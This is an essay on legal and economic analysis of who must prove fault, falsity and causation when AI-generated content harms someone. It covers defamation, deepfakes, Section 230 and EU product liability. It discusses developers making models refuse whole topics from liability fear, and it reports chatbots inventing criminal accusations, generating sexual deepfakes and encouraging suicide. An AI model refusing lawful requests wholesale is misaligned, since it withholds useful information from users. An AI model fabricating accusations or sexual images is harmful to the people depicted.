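# Who Should Bear the Burden of Proof When AI-Generated Content Harms an Individual

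## What has to be proved, and the three ways of allocating the task

Content produced by generative AI can injure particular people. A chatbot may falsely state that someone committed a crime, an image tool may turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual picture of the person in it, and a model may reproduce an artist's work closely enough to compete with the original. An injured person who sues has to prove certain facts. The rules on the burden of proof determine which side has to prove each fact, and which side loses if neither can. For AI-generated content, legislators and judges in several countries are still working out how to divide this burden between the person harmed and the companies behind the technology.

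Those companies have different roles. A developer builds and trains a model. A deployer offers a model to the public inside a product, and is often the developer too, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. A platform hosts or spreads what its users post. These roles can overlap. For example, xAI develops the Grok model, offers it as a chatbot, and runs it on X, a social network under the same ownership.

### Burdens, standards, presumptions and disclosure

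Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties, which the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The burden of persuasion determines which party loses if the evidence is closely balanced. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence at a given point in the case, and a party that presents none can lose the issue before anyone weighs the evidence.

A customer is pouring mineral water when the glass bottle explodes and cuts her hand. She sues the bottler and meets her burden of production by bringing the fragments, a hospital record and a friend who saw her pouring normally. The bottler answers that she had knocked the bottle against the tap. If the judge finds the two accounts equally believable, the customer loses, because she carries the burden of persuasion. The standard of proof is a separate rule that sets how convinced the judge must be. In most civil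 cases the standard is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50 per cent, which American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. For certain facts courts require "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a higher standard but lower than the "beyond reasonable doubt" used in criminal cases.

A court can help the customer without moving the whole burden to the bottler. It can order disclosure (called discovery in the US), which makes the bottler hand over evidence such as the factory's inspection records for that batch. It can also apply a rebuttable presumption, which means that once she has shown certain facts, the court takes another fact as true unless the bottler disproves it. In the notes to their 2024 product liability law, which EU Monitor reprints as *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), EU legislators asked courts to presume a defect when a glass bottle explodes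 in foreseeable use.

The burden of persuasion can decide a case by itself. The judge who first heard the Schaffers' complaint against their school district placed the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district, and the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise" and ruled for the parents. An appeals court put the burden back on the parents, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2005, applying the ordinary rule that whoever seeks relief bears the risk of failing to prove the claim. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the majority that very few cases end in such a tie. That is probably right when both sides can present their evidence. The burden matters more often when evidence is missing. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) explains that a claimant who bears the burden loses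 if nobody introduces any evidence. Evidence is often missing when AI-generated content causes harm.

### Five facts, and who holds the evidence

Three invented cases illustrate the gap. An employer asks a chatbot about a private citizen with no criminal record, and the answer includes a fraud conviction. A student finds a sexual deepfake of herself on a social network, meaning a fabricated or altered sexual image of an identifiable person who did not consent to it. A classmate made it with an image tool from a photograph she had posted. An illustrator learns that a stranger typed a short description into an image model and got back one of her published drawings, almost line for line.

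People in similar positions have already sued. The Congressional Research Service, in *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), described a man who sued Microsoft because an AI summary in Bing mixed facts about him with facts about someone with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in March 2026, alleging that Grok turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material, as Miller (2026) reported in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*. Artists have been suing the makers of image models since 2023.

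To win damages, a person in any of these positions normally has to prove five things: who or what produced the content; that it is wrongful (false, non-consensual or copied); that someone was at fault; that the fault caused the harm; and how large the loss is. The list varies by claim. In copyright law, for example, a direct copier is generally liable without proof of carelessness. Different people hold the evidence for each of the five.

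| Fact | What the victim usually has | What others have |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the content | A screenshot or a link | User: the prompt and the account. Platform: upload records. Deployer: logs of requests and outputs. Developer: records of which model version was running |
| Wrongfulness | Proof of a clean record, her own testimony that she never consented, or the dated original drawing | User: any messages about consent. Developer: the training data, which may include the drawing |
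| Fault | Copies of complaints she sent | User: messages revealing intent. Platform: earlier reports and its response to them. Deployer: filter settings. Developer: test results, and files on safeguards it considered and rejected |
| Causation | Testimony from an employer, classmates or clients who saw the content | Platform: views and shares. Deployer and developer: data on whether a safeguard would have stopped the output |
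| Size of the loss | Medical bills, lost wages, lost commissions | Platform: the size of the audience |

A safeguard here is any measure that lowers the chance of harmful output, such as a filter, a refusal, a block on a name, or record-keeping. Record-keeping is included because the same prompt can produce a different output each time, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, so the citizen cannot rely on asking the chatbot again in front of a judge. If the employer took no screenshot and the deployer kept no log, the citizen's only evidence of the answer is the employer's memory.

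He also has to prove every fact his claim requires. If he has a 70 per cent chance of proving each of the five, and the chances are independent, his chance of winning is about 17 per cent (0.7 to the fifth power). It rises to 24 per cent if he does not have to prove fault, and to 34 per cent if he does not have to prove causation either. The 70 per cent is invented, and real facts are not independent (a log that proves the source often helps with causation), but the arithmetic gives an idea of why so much of the legal argument concerns relieving claimants of one fact at a time.

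The obvious objection to making the victim prove all this is that the defendant knows more. The Schaffers raised it too, citing an older statement that fairness does not require a litigant to prove facts "peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary". The U.S. Supreme Court called this their most plausible argument but rejected it, noting that people very often have to prove things their opponents know better. But O'Connor relied heavily on what Congress had already given parents: a right to see all the school's records on their child, an independent expert evaluation at public expense, and the chance to recover lawyers' fees if they won. A person defamed by a chatbot has no comparable help. In an American court he can usually get discovery, but only after his complaint survives the company's first attempt to dismiss it, and he pays for the expert himself. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg,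 dissenting, would have allocated the burden differently on grounds of policy, convenience and fairness. Under either justice's reasoning, the case for leaving the burden on the claimant is weaker for AI output than it was for school plans.

### Three regimes

Under notice-and-takedown, a host has no duty until someone reports a specific item. The victim identifies the item and states why it is unlawful, and the host normally removes it without a court testing her statement. She does not have to prove fault, causation or loss, but she gets only removal, not money. American law uses this model for copyright and, since the Take It Down Act of 2025, for intimate images, including fabricated ones. In copyright, a host that responds properly keeps a safe harbour, a protection from liability for companies that meet stated conditions. A host that ignores the report can lose that protection, but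 the victim then has to prove her claim in the ordinary way. The model suits the student, who wants a particular image removed from a particular address. It does much less for the citizen, because there may be no posted item to report and the chatbot can repeat the false claim of a conviction to the next employer who asks.

A duty of care starts earlier, when a company begins running a service the law covers, and continues whether or not anyone complains. (In negligence suits, "duty of care" refers instead to the care one person owes another.) The company has to assess foreseeable harms and take steps to reduce them. The leading example is Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces. The regulator demands documents, investigates, and has to establish that the company fell short. The victim doesn't have to prove anything, which spares her the cost and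 exposure of a lawsuit, but she usually gets no compensation. Any fine goes to the state, and she benefits if the duty prevents further images from appearing.

Developer liability is the regime that can compensate the victim, who sues the company that built the model. In negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care, she has to prove all five facts. Strict liability drops the fault requirement. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), due to apply to products sold from December 2026, imposes strict liability and treats AI systems as products. The claimant has to prove damage, a defect and the link between them, and can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Courts are to presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses disclosure, or if the product lacks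 logging that the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The legislators said in the recitals, available on EU Monitor, that they wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof. They also kept the range of compensable harm narrow, so medically certified psychological injury counts, but privacy infringement and pure economic loss do not trigger liability by themselves. The student with a diagnosis may therefore have a claim under the directive, while the citizen who only lost a job offer probably does not and would have to sue under national defamation law.

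### Section 230 and a model's own output

In the United States a claimant may lose before the court considers any of the five facts. Section 230, part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker of any information provided by another" content provider. If the student's classmate makes the deepfake elsewhere and posts it on a social network, the student can sue the classmate, but generally not the network for publishing it. Congress was reacting to rulings that had made services liable for the posts they missed because they had removed others. *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), given to the Senate by the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, who wants AI companies to face liability, is a critical history of what followed. Before the statute, a distributor that knew of harmful material and left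 it up could be liable. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) a federal appeals court held that Section 230 ended that liability. Reporting a defamatory post to a platform in the United States therefore creates no duty to remove it, and notice-and-takedown exists only where Congress has legislated for it.

Section 230 does not affect intellectual property law, so it does not bar the illustrator's claim. It also does not apply to federal criminal law or certain sex-trafficking suits. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in a case that FindLaw publishes as *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Meta and TikTok therefore could not appeal immediately, as of right, after a trial judge let claims over their effects on young users proceed. This matters a good deal to claimants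 who need a company's records, because a company that loses the argument early will usually face discovery before it can appeal.

This protection depends on someone else having provided the content. When a chatbot falsely writes that a person was convicted of a crime, it is hard to identify that someone else. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for the "creation or development" of information, as Lawfare noted in discussing Grok, and a company that trained and runs the model seems to fit. Many courts ask whether the company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In the best-known example, the flatmate-finding site Roommates.com kept its protection for an open text box in which users wrote whatever they liked, but lost it for search tools it had designed to sort listings by sex and by the presence of children.

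The Congressional Research Service set out commentators' arguments on both sides. Those who favour protection liken a chatbot to a search engine or an autocomplete tool because it responds to a user's prompt, draws on text that other people wrote, and applies the same process to lawful and unlawful answers. Opponents reply that a model can invent a claim that appears nowhere in its training data, in which case there is no other author. Justice Neil Gorsuch leaned towards this view at a 2023 hearing. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* quotes him as saying that AI output "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". The opponents' argument seems stronger for the citizen, whose conviction the model made up, than it would be if the chatbot had accurately quoted a newspaper's mistake.

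By February 2026 no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative output, according to the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*. In March a federal court rejected a Section 230 defence in a case where Meta's AI tools had allegedly helped write advertisements, but later dismissed the case on other grounds (Goldman 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*).

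A claimant who gets past Section 230 still has to prove the claim. In *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), lawyers at Quinn Emanuel reviewed the first cases and found that many suits over chatbots proceed as negligence, product liability or defamation claims in which the statute never comes up. They expect courts to decide whether a system is a neutral intermediary or a product based on the record of how the company designed, trained and deployed it, and the company holds that record.

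## Economic theory: how the burden of proof changes the incentive to build safeguards

Rules about proof affect a company's decisions before anyone sues it. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to pay for a filter that would stop its chatbot inventing criminal convictions. If it cares only about money, it will buy the filter when the filter costs less than the damages it would otherwise pay. Those damages depend on how much harm the filter prevents, how many victims sue, and how many of those can prove their case. The harder it is to prove a case, the less the developer expects to pay. If one victim in ten can win, the developer pays ten cents for each dollar of harm, so it has no financial reason to spend eleven cents to prevent that dollar of harm.

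Reputation and conscience matter too, of course, but most of the economic theory leaves them out.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Courts that use Hand's test have to make this comparison themselves, with whatever figures the parties bring. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposed a test that does not require courts to make it. The court asks only which party was better placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. That party, the "cheapest cost avoider", pays whether or not it was careless.

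The test is easy to apply when a chatbot falsely describes a citizen as a convicted fraudster. He could not have prevented the statement and did not know that anyone had asked about him, while the developer can measure how often its model invents convictions and the deployer can block his name. The sexual deepfake is a harder case, because the classmate who made it could have avoided the harm simply by not requesting it. But Calabresi and Hirschoff ask who is best placed to weigh the costs as well as to act, and a student with a grudge is unlikely to weigh them carefully. A developer can also prevent many such deepfakes at once by having its model refuse these requests.

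Like any strict liability rule, their test does not consider fault, so the victim does not need the developer's internal test results. The victim must still prove where the content came from and that it caused the harm.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, asked the broader question of when the law should rely on lawsuits and when a regulator should set safety rules in advance. He identified four considerations. Companies often know more about their own risks than a regulator does, which favours liability because it leaves the choice of precaution to them. Administrative cost usually favours liability too, since courts act only after somebody suffers harm, while a regulator has to inspect careful and careless companies alike. The other two favour regulation. A company may lack the money to pay for the harm it does, or it may never be sued, and either possibility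 weakens the threat of damages.

Many people harmed by AI-generated content are unlikely to sue. A man may never learn that a chatbot called him a criminal in front of a prospective employer. A student may not want to put a sexual deepfake of herself before a court. An illustrator who lost $2,000 in commissions will struggle to find a lawyer. These obstacles weaken liability as a deterrent, but regulation has a weakness too, because developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. In a working paper with the same title, Shavell (1983) concluded that liability should mainly control the typical accidents of tort law, and that the law should directly constrain activities with serious hazards to health or the environment. Harm from AI content has features of both, since each injury is small and personal, like an ordinary tort, but the injuries are numerous and often invisible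 to the victims, like pollution. This supports using both liability and regulation, since each covers part of the other's weakness.

### Who should bring the evidence, and how strong it should be

*Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* treats the burden of production as a way to save money on lawsuits. In its model both sides know what the evidence shows. The side with the burden brings the evidence only if it helps, and the other side brings nothing. If the victim has the burden, someone pays for evidence only in cases where the defendant did wrong. If the defendant has it, someone pays only in cases where he did not. The victim should therefore have the burden if

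probability of wrongdoing × victim's cost of proof < probability of no wrongdoing × defendant's cost of proof.

Hay and Spier illustrate this with an example in which people obey the law 90 per cent of the time and the victim's evidence costs 50 per cent more than the defendant's. The victim should still have the burden, unless what the court already knows is at least six times as likely after wrongdoing as after proper conduct (0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 1.5) = 6). A surgical instrument left inside a patient would probably pass that test. Courts treat such accidents under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets the accident itself count as evidence of carelessness.

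With generative AI, the cost gap is probably much wider than 50 per cent, because the victim has to obtain records that the developer already holds. If her evidence costs ten times as much as the developer's (an invented figure), the threshold falls from six to 0.9. The developer should then bear the burden even when the output is not evidence for either side.

Opponents of shifting the burden can cite a result from the same model. If the legal standard of care is efficient, both sides can see the evidence, and proof costs little relative to the sum at stake, then who bears the burden doesn't affect how careful anyone is, because a careless defendant loses and a careful one wins under either rule. Anyone who argues that the burden matters for safeguards therefore has to explain which of these conditions fails. For AI output, at least two often do, because the developer holds the logs and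 test results, and proving a $20,000 claim may cost more than $20,000.

Economists disagree about what follows when the conditions fail. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) allows for evidence that is imperfect and that the parties may distort. It concludes that the ordinary "more likely than not" standard can still produce the right level of care, although it can also produce bad outcomes, and that telling courts who has the burden helps them to coordinate on a good outcome. In *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, Sanchirico (2008) found that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, the incentive is strongest if the other party has the burden. In a dispute over a developer's safeguards, that other party is the victim. An incentive that depends on the victim's evidence is probably weak if she can hardly ever get any, but the finding is a reason not to assume that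 a heavier burden on the company always makes the product safer.

*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) addresses a separate question, how strong the evidence should be, by comparing courts with doctors. A sensible doctor deciding on surgery considers what the operation would do to a healthy patient and what the disease would do to an untreated one, as well as whether the disease is more than 50 per cent likely. In law, imposing liability deters harmful acts because people expect to pay for them, but the same expectation leads people to give up some harmless acts, an effect called chilling. Kaplow would accept weak evidence when the harm is severe and easy to deter and there is little harmless activity to chill, and demand strong evidence when the reverse is true.

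By that reasoning, the standard of proof should differ between kinds of AI content. An image tool loses little of value by refusing to undress people in photographs, but a chatbot that refuses to discuss anyone's criminal record withholds a lot of useful information, including accurate answers about real convictions. A demanding standard also does not reliably protect the innocent. Kaplow points out that where investigations begin only after a harm appears, a higher standard weakens deterrence, so there are more harms, more investigations and more chances to blame the wrong person.

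### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer's chatbot produces a million outputs, ten of which cause $20,000 of harm each. Another 20 people bring unfounded claims of the same size, perhaps because a different company's model wrote the text. A $40,000 safeguard would cut the real harms from ten to five but leave the unfounded claims unchanged. Every real victim sues, nobody settles, and there are no legal costs. The safeguard is worthwhile for society because it would prevent $100,000 of harm.

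| | Rule A: the victim proves everything | Rule B: the developer must disprove liability | Rule C: the court presumes liability unless the developer proves it had the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real claims that succeed | 10% | 60% | 60% without the safeguard, 10% with it |
| Unfounded claims that succeed | 2% | 20% | 20% without the safeguard, 2% with it |
| Developer's cost without the safeguard | $28,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
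| Developer's cost with the safeguard | $58,000 | $180,000 | $58,000 |
| Does it install the safeguard? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Real victims who receive payment, on average | 1 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 1 in 10 of the remaining 5 |

Under Rule A, without the safeguard, one real claim succeeds on average, for $20,000 in damages, and the unfounded claims cost $8,000. The safeguard would cost the developer $40,000 and save it $10,000 in damages, so the developer does not install it.

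Under Rule B the developer often fails to disprove liability. Without the safeguard, it pays $120,000 on real claims and $80,000 on unfounded ones, a total of $200,000. With the safeguard, it pays $60,000 on real claims, $80,000 on unfounded ones and $40,000 for the safeguard, a total of $180,000, so it is $20,000 better off. But if the chatbot earns less than $180,000 per million outputs, the developer loses money on it and may withdraw it. The safeguard and the five remaining harms cost society only $140,000, so if the chatbot earns between those two figures, withdrawing it deprives the public of a product that could have paid for all the damage it did.

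Under Rule C, the developer can reduce its costs by installing the safeguard. Without it, the developer faces the same $200,000 as under Rule B. With it, victims must again prove everything, so the developer pays $10,000 on real claims, $8,000 on unfounded ones and $40,000 for the safeguard, a total of $58,000. It therefore installs the safeguard and keeps the product on the market. On average, the five people the chatbot still harms recover $10,000 of their combined $100,000 loss.

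If every victim sues, the developer's decision to install the safeguard under Rules A and B depends only on the chance that a real claim succeeds. The safeguard prevents $100,000 of harm, so it saves the developer $100,000 multiplied by that chance, and it pays for itself only if the chance is above 40 per cent. The share of victims who sue matters just as much. At Rule B's success rate of 60 per cent, the incentive disappears once fewer than two-thirds of victims sue.

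Unfounded claims don't affect the decision to build the safeguard, because the developer pays them either way. They do affect whether the product stays on the market. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* gives a reason to expect more unfounded claims under Rule B. A defendant with the burden will pay something to avoid the expense of proving his innocence, and people with bad claims know this. If the number of unfounded claims doubled to 40, the developer's cost with the safeguard would rise to $260,000.

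Rule C depends on the law naming the right safeguard. Installing it cuts the developer's damages by $182,000, so the developer would pay up to that much for it, even though it prevents only $100,000 of harm. The developer would even pay $150,000 for a filter that did nothing, because that plus the $28,000 it would pay under Rule A's success rates is still less than $200,000. Whoever writes the list of approved safeguards therefore has a lot of power, and a list that nobody updates could be worse than none. Rule C depends less on courts accepting proof that the safeguard was installed. If they accepted it only half the time, the developer's expected cost would be $119,000, and it would still install the safeguard.

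### Missing records and empty pockets

Rule A penalizes record-keeping, which is a safeguard. Suppose the developer starts to keep complete logs, and as a result 60 per cent of real claims succeed and every unfounded one fails. Its damages rise from $28,000 to $120,000, so it would save money by deleting the logs.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describes a similar problem with how companies release their models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can record how people use it, but it has no such record if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and lets anyone run a copy. People harmed by a published model will find it harder to show which model caused the harm, so requiring them to prove causation rewards the riskier release. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would make this worse,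 because under negligence a jury can at least hold the riskier choice against the developer.

Liability also gives a company reasons not to test for risks or publish what it finds, because records of its safety work also show what it knew. Ramakrishnan doubts that any liability rule can solve this problem and wants the law to give independent experts or officials the power to check developers in advance. A narrower remedy is to penalize companies that fail to produce evidence, as the European product liability directive does with its presumption about missing logs.

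A developer that cannot pay damages, which economists call "judgment-proof", may also have no reason to install a safeguard. Suppose the developer in the worked example has only $100,000, and the number of successful claims always equals the average. Under Rule B it would owe $200,000 in damages without the safeguard, or $140,000 after spending $40,000 to install it. It goes bankrupt and its owners lose everything in either case, so they gain nothing from the safeguard. The company would need more than $180,000 before Rule B gave it a reason to install one. Under Rule C the same company installs the safeguard, pays $58,000 in all and survives.

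Ramakrishnan makes this argument about disasters. A developer with less than a trillion dollars might have two ways of releasing a model, one with a 1 per cent risk of causing a trillion dollars of damage and the other with a 1 per cent risk of causing five trillion. Under strict liability it has no financial reason to choose the first, since either accident would ruin it. Under negligence it might escape liability by showing that it took more care. The same logic applies to a small company facing $20,000 claims. It also supports regulation, because a regulator can require safeguards from a company that has nothing to lose in court.

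### Lawful speech, small companies and the replies

The example assumes that the safeguard has no downside for users, which favours shifting the burden. Instead of the $40,000 filter, a developer could use a $5,000 block that makes the chatbot refuse every question about anyone's criminal record. If the block prevents the same five harms, a developer under Rule B saves $35,000 by choosing it. The developer's calculation leaves out the accurate answers that users lose.

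Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, written for the American free-speech organisation FIRE, expects developers to behave in much this way. He cites *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two mushroom gatherers needed liver transplants after eating a species that a published encyclopaedia described as safe. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, partly because the fear of liability would stop people from writing about useful subjects that carry some risk. The U.S. Supreme Court had recognised the same danger in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). Tone argues that the danger is greater for AI because a developer, unlike a newspaper, cannot read each sentence before it is published, and so would have to use "blunt tools", such as closing off whole subjects.

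This worry has a more general economic version. A developer captures only part of the value of a good answer, while strict liability charges it for all the damage from a bad one. Ramakrishnan's example is a user who asks about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer pays whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse far too often. If it pays only when giving the answer was unreasonable, its interests match the public's more closely. Supporters of strict liability, including Shavell, reply that the state should keep liability strict and subsidise activities with wide benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy does not change any particular decision about what the model should say, so the developer would take the money and still refuse the question about doses. Ramakrishnan seems right, because a subsidy precise enough to work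 would have to reward individual kinds of answer, and no government is likely to run one.

The speech argument is weaker for the three kinds of harm at issue here than for bad advice. Tone wants to protect AI output that the law would protect if it came from a book or a stranger. But the law does not protect in the same way a book that falsely accuses a named private citizen of fraud, or a stranger who hands round a fabricated sexual picture of a student. Over-blocking is still a worry, because a nervous developer may refuse lawful answers and images along with harmful ones. Researchers have measured wrongful removals under notice-and-takedown, but a model's wrongful refusals are harder to detect. A legislature can limit over-blocking by shifting the burden of proof on one fact only. If the developer has to prove that it took care, but the citizen still has to prove that the statement about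 him was false, a developer whose chatbot repeats a true conviction has less to fear. Ramakrishnan adds that judges in negligence cases can dismiss weak claims early, for example by ruling that the developer owed no duty, which is harder to do under a strict rule.

Small developers have a separate complaint, that a safeguard may cost $40,000 whether a company produces 100,000 outputs or a million. At that price, the safeguard prevents more harm than it costs only above 400,000 outputs, but Rule C would push companies to buy it from about 220,000. A company with fewer than 220,000 outputs would do better to go without it and pay about 20 cents an output in damages, while a company with a million outputs would pay less than six cents an output for damages and the safeguard together. Insurance may not close the gap, since Ramakrishnan expects insurers to struggle with models that people can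 misuse in so many ways.

One answer is to let small companies satisfy the condition with a rented filter. Exempting them altogether would be harder to defend, because the smallest companies are also the most likely to be judgment-proof, and an image tool can injure a student just as badly when its maker is tiny.

### Negligence with an easier start

Ramakrishnan wants to keep negligence as the main rule and change how a victim proves carelessness. He accepts that the present burden can be unfair. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, the family will probably find evidence of carelessness eventually, but the expense of finding it lowers what they can get in a settlement and may put them off suing. Expert witnesses are also scarce, because many people who understand these models used to work for the companies that build them, may still own shares in those companies, or depend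 on the companies for access.

His remedy is a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine. A victim who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way would meet her burden of production on carelessness, and a jury could find for her without further evidence of it. A stronger version would also shift the burden of persuasion, so that the developer loses unless it proves reasonable care. Courts could recognise a malfunction by asking whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, whether it violates clear expectations of safety, or whether it contradicts what the developer intended. Because the developer can still win by proving care, even a company close to insolvency has some reason to be careful.

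The justification resembles the one for the surgical instrument. A gross malfunction is much more likely if the developer was careless than if it was careful. This may hold less well for an invented conviction than for a chatbot that urges a child to die. Even carefully built models sometimes make things up, so a single invented conviction may be only weak evidence of carelessness. Repeated false statements about the same man after he has complained would be much stronger evidence. The sexual deepfake is hard to call a malfunction because the model did what the user asked. It would count as one only if the court looked to the developer's own ban on such images or to what the public expects of an image tool.

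Ramakrishnan points out that American negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, and the citizen and the student mainly suffer those kinds of harm. Without a duty, the claim fails before the burden of proof matters. He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release models that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. His main examples are fraud and sexualised conversations with children, but a false accusation of crime seems similar enough for the duty to cover it.

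Victims would still have to prove causation. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that strict liability is the better rule because victims will rarely be able to show that a missing test or filter would have prevented their injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claimants. His authorities include *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Calabresi, by then a federal judge, held that if an act is negligent because it raises the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

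Some scholars object that easing the victim's burden of proof would deprive the public of information, because victims who have to prove carelessness uncover documents that regulators and journalists can use. Ramakrishnan thinks it is wrong to make injured people pay for that public service. He also notes that evidence of bad conduct can raise damages, which is why families suing OpenAI over suicides already allege that the company rushed its safety testing.

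If his doctrine raised the success rate of real claims above 40 per cent in the worked example, the developer would install the safeguard. The effect of the milder version is hard to predict because a jury decides whether the developer was careless. Moving the burden of persuasion would be more likely to reach that level, but more unfounded claims would also succeed.

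## Defamation cases: who must prove falsity and fault when a chatbot invents a fact

Ramakrishnan's doctrine is still a proposal. People who have sued over facts a chatbot invented have mostly relied on defamation law, which protects reputation against false statements. Judges developed it for newspapers and gossips, and countries differ on who must prove what.

### Where each country starts

In the United States, a defamation claimant must show a false and damaging statement of fact, its publication (meaning only that a third party received it), fault, and damages. Two White & Case lawyers set out these elements in Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025). The older common law presumed that a damaging statement was false and left the speaker to prove it true. The U.S. Supreme Court changed this in stages to protect free speech.

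In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that a public official suing for defamation must prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was, and does not require spite. The Court later applied the same rule to public figures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), which concerned a lawyer whom a magazine had falsely described as having a criminal record, the Court let states set a lower standard for private people, provided they required some fault. Most states chose negligence. *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986) held that a private person who sues a newspaper over a matter of public concern must also prove that the statement was false. Justice O'Connor accepted that this would protect some false statements that nobody can disprove, but thought that better than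 deterring true ones. The Court left open whether the rule covers defendants outside the news media, so it is unclear whether a chatbot company could rely on it.

In England the claimant does not have to prove falsity or, in general, fault. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a defendant who relies on the defence of truth must show that the statement is substantially true. The claimant must prove that publication caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. The UK Supreme Court held in *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019) that this depends on the statement's actual effect as well as on how bad the words sound. The defendant has other defences, such as a reasonable belief that publishing was in the public interest.

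In German courts, the burden of proof depends on how damaging the claim is. The criminal code punishes anyone who asserts a disparaging fact about another person unless the fact is provably true. Civil courts apply the same rule, so the speaker generally has to prove that a damaging claim is true. If the claim is harmless, the person it concerns has to prove it false. The burden can also shift back to that person if the speaker carefully researched a matter of public interest.

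The burden of proof on falsity matters much more for vague accusations than for the citizen's invented fraud conviction, which a criminal record check would disprove. If a chatbot writes that several unnamed women have accused a man of harassment, he has no record to show that nobody has. Under the *Hepps* rule he may lose for that reason alone, while in England or Germany the company would lose.

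### What Mark Walters failed to prove

The first American case to reach a reasoned judgment began in 2023, when the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the answer included a claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters had no part in the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of either offense. He sued OpenAI in Georgia. The judge refused to dismiss the case, without giving reasons, and it went through discovery. In May 2025 she granted OpenAI summary judgment, ruling without a trial because Walters's evidence could not support a verdict in his favor.

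Walters had proved little except that the statement was false. Riehl had not believed it. ChatGPT's output had included a warning that it could not open the link he provided, he had the real court document, and he established within about an hour and a half that the answer was wrong. The judge concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters also conceded that he had lost nothing, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

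Walters also failed to prove fault. OpenAI's expert testified about the company's efforts to reduce errors and warn users, and Walters offered no witness to rebut that testimony. He argued that releasing a tool known to make things up was careless, but the judge said that accepting this argument would in effect impose strict liability. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, and he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

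*Walters* is a narrow precedent on whether readers would take an answer as fact, since few people who ask a chatbot about a stranger have the original document open beside it. An employer who gets a plain answer about a fraud conviction has less reason to doubt it. The ruling on fault applies more broadly. Under it, a claimant needs evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and so probably needs an expert and the developer's files. Ramakrishnan wants to spare victims that expense.

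OpenAI's warnings helped its defense on both whether the answer read as a statement of fact and whether the company was at fault. Google has since used disclaimers for both purposes. In January 2026 it told a federal judge in Chicago that ordinary users would not believe that its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, convey facts, according to the legal news service Mealey's in *Google* (2026). This argument is weak in general, because a warning attached to every answer does not tell the reader which one is false. The Bloomberg Government article advises companies that disclaimers alone are insufficient.

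### Getting as far as discovery

Two later American claimants have got past a motion to dismiss, at which a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a claim. One is Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He had sued Meta first and later dropped that suit, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* noted, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that no American court had yet awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. Starbuck listed 22 statements from August to October 2025, including that he had been convicted of assault, had shot a man in the leg, and faced accusations of raping a minor. Google did not argue that any of them was true.

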